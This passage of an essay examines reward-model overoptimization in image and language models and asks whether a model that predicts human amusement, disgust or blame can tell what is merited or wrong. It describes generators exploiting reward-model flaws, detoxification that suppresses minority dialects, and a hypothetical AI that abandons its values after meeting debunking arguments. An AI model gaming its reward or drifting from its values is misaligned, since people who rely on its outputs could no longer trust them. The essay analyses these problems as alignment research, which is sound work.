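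The penalty seems mainly to delay defects. Liang and colleagues found in May 2026 that generators trained with it took longer to reach a given reward, but had similar defects once they reached it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) similarly reports that, for language models, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the original system.

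Another remedy is to stop early. The same 2022 study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When a system generated n answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that can depend on the size of the smaller reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared at twice that distance. A developer who knew α and β could stop at the peak. Without a gold model, however, finding the peak means asking people about the outputs again and again.

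Using several reward models helps when their errors differ, because averaging can cancel those errors but not errors the models share. When Liang and colleagues rewarded a generator only for including the requested objects, it began leaving out backgrounds. Adding HPS brought the backgrounds back. With enough training, the generator could still fall back on such shortcuts, so the researchers also recommend stopping training early. In Hong and colleagues' study, combining HPS with the object detector still produced oversaturated colors and broken shapes. HPS, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score may share errors because all three build on CLIP.

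Several reward models can also fail together if developers set the same target for every prompt. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the highest score a good picture can reach depends on the prompt. A picture of a sunset can score higher than one of a pile of rubbish, so a generator trained to reach the sunset's score with the rubbish can only do so by exploiting flaws in the reward models. The researchers instead had the generator draw 50 pictures for each prompt and used the best combinations of scores among them as the target. Annotators preferred the resulting pictures to the original generator's in 76 percent of comparisons.

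A reward model built to catch a known defect can work well against it. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example pictures to refine the instructions for a vision-language model that looks for broken shapes. The model gave the picture without broken shapes the higher score in 80 percent of their pairs. When they added it to HPS, realism on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Such a reward model also helps only with defects that somebody has already noticed.

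### Low toxicity and high funniness

A system can always lower its toxicity score by saying less, so the likely damage is a loss in what it can say or understand. In 2021, Xu and colleagues found that making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and mentions of minority groups. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *CausalDetox* to warn that such training may suppress harmless language, particularly from minority voices.

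This is probably due to the ratings, since some raters are more offended than others by posts in African American English. A system that learns to lower a score based on such ratings may avoid the dialect as well as the insults. The score's average accuracy would understate this failure, because the failure would affect almost entirely one group of speakers.

Newer methods are designed to change less of the model. *CausalDetox* identifies the attention heads, small components of a language model, that contribute most to toxic text, and alters only those. It reduced toxicity by up to 5.34 percent more than other methods while keeping the text fluent. A narrower change might do less harm to minority dialects, but an overall fluency score could easily hide a loss of fluency in a dialect that makes up little of the test. Reporting fluency separately for each dialect would show whether that harm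 remains.

*HumorGen* comes close to testing what happens when a system optimizes a learned concept of humor, since Llama chose the jokes used to train its joke-writing model. But choosing training examples is much weaker optimization than repeatedly adjusting a model to raise a score. In the oogiri study, Gemini rated answers borrowed from unrelated prompts almost as highly as the most popular answers, though people found the borrowed ones unfunny. This suggests that stronger optimization, such as training a model to raise Gemini's ratings, would do little to favor good answers over random remarks.

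Training the reward model on an audience's votes should remove such an obvious error, but the model's score would still be a weak target for optimization. With a correlation of 0.5, the calculation for normal errors gives a top-scoring caption a true value of only 25 percent of its score, with the rest due to error.

### Whether stronger reward models reduce the damage

Ba and colleagues report that reward models that predicted people's choices poorly were easier to exploit. CLIP's scores matched those choices 60 percent of the time, HPS's 73 percent, and the newer HP model's 88 percent. Training a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised its CLIP score by 7 percent and lowered its HP score by 4 percent. People preferred their final generator to one trained only on HPS in 74 percent of comparisons, but to one trained only on HP in 61 percent. This suggests that training on HP, the more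 accurate model, did less harm than training on HPS, though the two models also differ in other ways.

More ratings should also help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula that relates performance under optimization to the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the paper's experiments. The experiments used a large reward model as the standard of true quality, so they can't detect errors that this model shares with the smaller ones.

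Grace and Barnett could take these results as support, because exploitable errors become rarer as reward models learn a concept better, much as image generators came to draw fewer deformed faces. Soares could reply that rarer errors only delay the problem, since a more powerful system can search more. If the purple haze occurred in one picture in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the decline would begin after about ten times as many pictures. In the 2022 scaling study, larger language models exploited the reward model about as much as smaller ones did, which is somewhat reassuring. But the study covered a limited range of sizes, and today's models are far more capable.

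Developers can also collect ratings of the optimized outputs and retrain the reward model on them. An online summary of the 2022 work, also titled *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, predicts that repeating this will reduce failures on unfamiliar items but not the ordinary shortfall, the 19 percent in the first example. That shortfall is tolerable because true value still rises with the score. The failures on unfamiliar items are dangerous, and correcting them requires people who can recognize a bad result. This is easy when a picture has an extra limb, but few people could identify what was wrong with an AI's plan for an economy.

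## Whether predicting a response shows that it is deserved

More ratings can correct a model that mispredicts people, but they don't help if people respond badly in the first place. A crowd can laugh at a joke that isn't worth laughing at, or feel sick at the thought of something harmless. This matters for any argument that moves from jokes, pictures and insults to morality. The argument runs roughly as follows:

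1. Given enough ratings, a model can predict how raters respond to jokes, pictures, remarks and acts.
2. Raters respond much as suitable people would in suitable conditions.
3. A thing is funny, beautiful, disgusting or offensive if and only if it would cause a certain response in suitable people in suitable conditions.
4. So the model can tell what is funny, beautiful, disgusting or offensive.
5. An act is wrong if and only if it would cause blame in suitable people in suitable conditions.
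6. So a model that predicts blame can tell which acts are wrong.

The claim about prediction (1) is well supported for pictures and clear moral scenarios, but less so for jokes. The claim about raters (2) is often false, since raters get tired and mostly come from a few countries, but researchers could recruit better raters and give them more time. The definition of wrongness (5) is the weakest premise, because better data could not fix it. It appeals largely because it resembles the definitions of "funny" and the other terms (3), and all of these definitions use the word "cause". If the right word is "merit", a model could predict every response without knowing which responses were deserved.

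The philosopher John McDowell proposed an analogy between values and colors in the 1980s, but he has always insisted on a difference between them. In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), he explains colors by the responses that things cause, and values by responses that are "not merely elicited but merited". He adds that our thinking about values is a work in progress, so a theory of value shouldn't imply that we already have everything right.

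### One joke under four theories

Suppose a comedian tells a joke with a clever pun that relies on an insulting stereotype about immigrants. Eighty of the 100 people in the room laugh, and a model correctly predicts which 80. Philosophers disagree about whether their laughter makes the joke funny.

Dispositional theories come closest to implying that predicting a response shows it is deserved, though they need not treat tonight's audience as the standard. Lewis's version, first published in 1989, is about value in general. Applied to jokes, it would imply that a joke is funny if and only if we would be disposed to be amused by it under ideal conditions, which Lewis took to be those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Here that might include vividly imagining how the joke sounds to an immigrant. If 60 of the 80 would then stop laughing, the joke probably isn't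 funny by this standard, and a model of tonight's laughter gets it wrong. But a better model could in principle predict the change, because Lewis's theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology.

In a 1757 essay, David Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics with good sense, a delicate taste, long practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. Such critics might admire the pun but should not find the stereotype funny. A developer could follow Hume by training a model on experts' ratings, if people agreed on how to choose the experts. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which people laugh at two wine tasters for detecting a hint of leather and iron, until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. No such physical evidence can confirm an expert's judgment of a joke, and even the five experts in the *New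 Yorker* caption study agreed with one another only moderately.

McDowell and David Wiggins developed sensibility theories, on which a joke is funny if it merits amusement. McCauley (2007), in *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, quotes Wiggins as saying that a feeble jest doesn't belong with the things a "true judge" would find funny, which sounds much like Hume. McDowell (1987), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, asks how anyone could rank one sense of humor above another. He argues that Simon Blackburn's theory, on which we project our feelings onto the world, needs ranking principles that don't rely on finding things funny, and he doubts that such principles exist. He would instead start from our existing grasp of what is really funny and let the rankings follow from that. People would then have to discuss the joke itself, such as whether the pun works without the stereotype or the audience mainly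 enjoyed the insult. McDowell admits that this may produce few rankings, and that it risks presenting somebody's personal taste as objective.

The 80 laughs can't settle that discussion. McDowell imagines everyone coming to prefer the same flavor of ice cream without anyone having discovered a truth about ice cream. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, could be 1 in this case. It could also be 1 if everyone had correctly recognized how funny some jokes were, so a measure of agreement can't distinguish a coincidence of tastes from knowledge.

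Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson separate whether a joke is funny from whether it is wrong to laugh at it. They say that people who infer one from the other commit the "moralistic fallacy". Olson (2023), reviewing their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, explains that there might be reasons to be amused by a racist joke and moral reasons not to be. On this view, a joke may well be funny even if a virtuous listener isn't amused by it. This makes ratings hard to interpret, because some people who choose "not funny" will mean that the joke is weak, and others that nobody should laugh at it.

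D'Arms also denies that such questions are about what people tend to feel. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, he describes a teenager who feels deeply ashamed of being gay because his family and society condemn it, but who has become convinced that it isn't shameful. Even if a model could predict his shame and that of everyone else in his town, he could still be right that being gay isn't shameful.

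It is hard to see how to find out what people should be amused by or ashamed of, and Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson's book leaves this obscure. To defend anger as sometimes fitting, they point to a human concern that is deep, meaning impossible or very damaging to get rid of, and wide, meaning that many other commitments and tendencies reflect it. Researchers could partly measure both. But Olson points out that xenophobia might also be deep and wide. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, and Olson asks why it could not undermine anger as well. So even a complete survey of what people deeply and widely care about would not settle which responses are fitting.

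### From color to cruelty

With colors, the response a thing causes hardly differs from the one it merits. When someone with normal vision sees a white shirt in good light, it makes little sense to ask whether the shirt deserves to look white.

The gap between predicting a response and showing that it is deserved may be small for humor too. Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, argues that people apply "funny" correctly to whatever they themselves are disposed to find amusing under favorable conditions. Two people can then both be right when one calls a joke funny and the other denies it, whereas competent judges of color have to roughly agree. If Kölbel is right, predicting each person's amusement under favorable conditions would be enough to determine which jokes are funny for whom, though amusement is especially hard to predict. Kölbel considers the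 case for treating moral judgments the same way much less clear.

The reasons for being amused also seem weaker than moral reasons. Patridge and Jordan (2017), in *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes*, argue that reasons for amusement are non-compelling and can change with the joke's social setting. This suggests that someone can understand a funny joke and not be amused without making a mistake, whereas most of us think that someone who understands what torture is and doesn't mind it is making a serious mistake.

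The difference between causing a response and deserving it is easier to see with offense. If nobody in the room understands the language of an insult, nobody takes offense, though strong offense may be warranted.

The gap between predicting a response and showing that it is deserved seems widest for morality. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, notes that slavery always merited outrage, even if most people were once incapable of feeling it. A model trained on ratings from a slaveholding society could predict them as accurately as their reliability allows and still be wrong about slavery. Koons mainly criticizes theories that define wrongness by the feelings an act would cause. He quotes Lewis's worry that we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". It seems wrong to say that this would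 have made them values.

Koons also doubts that any single feeling corresponds to wrongness. After Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, one surviving monk expressed deep sadness for the stain on the soldiers' souls, rather than for his dead companions. Other people would feel anger or bitterness, and Koons thinks that all of these responses can be appropriate. Anger can also be appropriate for mere incompetence. A model therefore can't identify which acts are wrong by predicting one emotion, even if it predicts only merited instances of that emotion.

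Guilt raises a similar problem. D'Arms and Jacobson use the myth of Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet will succeed at Troy. They argue that even if he did what he morally ought to have done, guilt is fitting because he betrayed her. Olson replies that the killing could be permissible overall but wrong in one respect, and that guilt is a response to that wrong. This seems plausible, but then a single rating of how guilty Agamemnon should feel would not show whether he acted wrongly overall.

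Elijah Millgram raised another difficulty, which McCauley discusses. A joke that is very funny the first time isn't funny the hundredth time, and nobody thinks the bored listener is mistaken. If wrongness worked the same way, the hundredth holocaust would leave people indifferent, and their indifference would be appropriate. McCauley answers that sensibility theorists care about the responses of people with well-developed sensibilities, and a good person's horror would not fade. He adds that an Oscar Wilde play stays funny through more repetitions than a knock-knock joke. This seems right as a defense of the theory, but fading responses are a practical problem for datasets, because someone who labels violent threats all day may stop being shocked by them, and a model trained on those labels would learn the dulled response.

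Everyone could be wrong about what is funny for ordinary reasons, such as missing an allusion or laughing because the boss told the joke. It is harder to see how they could be wrong about a joke that still amused everyone after they had fully understood it and heard it in a good mood. Gaut's *Just Joking* (1998) describes a moralist who thinks that sexist and racist jokes earlier generations found hilarious are not funny at all. D'Arms and Jacobson could say instead that some of those jokes were funny but that people shouldn't have laughed. McDowell notes that humor in bad taste can be extremely funny. Sharadin takes a position in between, comic pluralism, on which a joke's immorality can make it more or less funny.

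The idea that everyone could be wrong seems at least easier to understand in morality than in humor, since slavery would still have been wrong if everyone had approved of it. If so, we can learn more about what is funny from a model that predicts laughter well than about what is wrong from a model that predicts blame equally well.

### Disgust as moral evidence

Some philosophers think a response can be evidence about morality even when nobody can justify it. The best-known defense of this view is Kass's (1998) essay on human cloning, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Kass argues that our horror at incest between a consenting father and daughter, or at eating human flesh, would not be suspect even if nobody could give a fully adequate argument for it. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, but he says that in crucial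 cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He treats widespread horror as prima facie evidence that something is wrong, and puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition. If he is right, a model that predicts disgust accurately already has some evidence about morality.

McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, reply that Kass gives no way to tell wise repugnance from unwise repugnance. Kass accepts that reason can overrule disgust at surgery, and disgust has led him to object to people licking ice cream in public. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the conduct of militant suffragettes was "little short of nauseating and disgusting". Most people once found interracial marriage repugnant. A model trained on ratings from those years would have learned these reactions, and testing it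 against the same raters would have scored them as correct.

McConnell and Kennett discuss Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but keeps helping him out of compassion. His compassion is a better guide than his principles. McConnell and Kennett conclude that emotions should inform moral judgment but can't justify it by themselves.

People often discount their own disgust. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell describe somebody who enjoys a dish called escamoles, then learns that it is ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, the person realizes that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. The person would have felt disgusted whether or not eating larvae conflicted with their values, so the disgust is weak evidence of a conflict. The person partly overrides the disgust,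 though some of it may remain.

This is an example of what statisticians call explaining away, and Bayes' rule shows how it works. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that eating some food conflicts with a person's values, and that the food would certainly disgust them if it did. Suppose also that foods that don't conflict with their values disgust them 10 percent of the time. After they feel disgust, the chance of a conflict is

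0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%

But if insects that don't conflict with their values disgust them 90 percent of the time, the chance is only

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 32%

which is barely higher than before the disgust.

The same reasoning could apply to cloning or interracial marriage, but somebody first has to decide which causes of disgust have nothing to do with morality. A person disgusted by interracial marriage in 1912 would probably not have attributed the feeling to prejudice. Disgust ratings record how strong the feeling was but not what caused it.

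### Whether a model could learn what is merited

However, models learn from much more than ratings. Language models' training text includes many reviews, apologies, complaints that a joke was in poor taste, and arguments about whether a complaint was fair. D'Arms describes judgments about what is funny or shameful as ways of regulating emotions, and people do much of this regulating in writing. McDowell thinks that we work out what is really funny, or right, by using concepts and reasons we already have, not from a standpoint outside them. A model that has learned those concepts and reasons has much of what we use to make these judgments, which gives some support to Grace and Barnett, who expect models to learn values as they learn other concepts.

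McCauley quotes McDowell's claim that anyone who shares a virtuous person's view that a situation calls for some action must also see a reason to act. By that standard, a model that could only report what virtuous people see would not fully share their view, even if its reports were accurate. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between predicting human approval and pursuing what people value.

A model might also learn to predict responses under ideal conditions if it is trained on the verdicts that people reach after learning more. Wentworth and Lorell's account makes this look feasible, because they think people update beliefs about their own values in the same way as beliefs about anything else.

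Someone would still have to decide which conditions are ideal. Koons cites an objection by Hallvard Lillehammer to any theory that defines morality by responses in privileged conditions. If those conditions are privileged regardless of what anyone thinks, then at least one evaluative fact doesn't depend on responses. If they are privileged because of how people would respond to them, the definition is circular or leads to an infinite regress. McDowell adds that reflection helps only people who can recognize the value in question. People who lacked that ability would not come to desire what was valuable, however much they reflected. A model could predict their reflective verdicts perfectly and still fail to identify what was valuable.

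Even a complete record of today's judgments might not determine what people should say about new cases. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, discusses a proposal to teach an AI human concepts using only factual questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and to leave the value judgments to people. He argues that this would fail in very unfamiliar situations, because people revise their concepts there in ways that depend on their values.

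Suppose a company grows meat from the cells of a living, consenting donor. People who object to cannibalism because it usually involves killing may decide that eating this meat isn't cannibalism, while those who object to treating the human body as food may decide that it is. The two groups could disagree about this case even if they had agreed about every earlier one.

Miles's argument, which he doesn't prove, is about datasets that leave values out. It counts less against training on ratings of insults or moral scenarios, which contain much information about what people value. But those ratings would settle the question about the meat only if they included cases that separate the two objections, or if people also gave their reasons. Models often matched people's verdicts on moral questions while choosing different reasons, so high accuracy on familiar cases would not show that a model would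 apply the concept to new cases as people do.

People can also give up a value after learning where it came from. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) starts with an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, according to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral values without tracking moral truth, so we lose our justification for holding them. Wentworth and Lorell's diner treated disgust at larvae in much the same way. Some debunking arguments target all moral values, and others target particular ones, such as favoring our own species.

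These arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad don't assume that they succeed. They argue that developers still have to deal with them, even if morality depends on human attitudes. Suppose somebody believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief after reflecting with full information, including how the belief evolved. If moral truth is whatever survives such reflection, the belief is false. A model of people's ideal responses would therefore have to predict which of their present values would survive.

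Training a model to do this could go wrong. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject prejudice in favor of our own species because that prejudice stems from tribal tendencies. The AI might then also reject the special importance of friends and family, which may have similar origins. Keeping debunking arguments out of its training would be risky too, since a capable AI would probably encounter them later and might change its values. Adding examples in which people reject a prejudice but stay loyal to their friends would help with that particular mistake, but Dale and Saad doubt anyone could collect a representative sample of debunking arguments, because new ones are so easy to invent.
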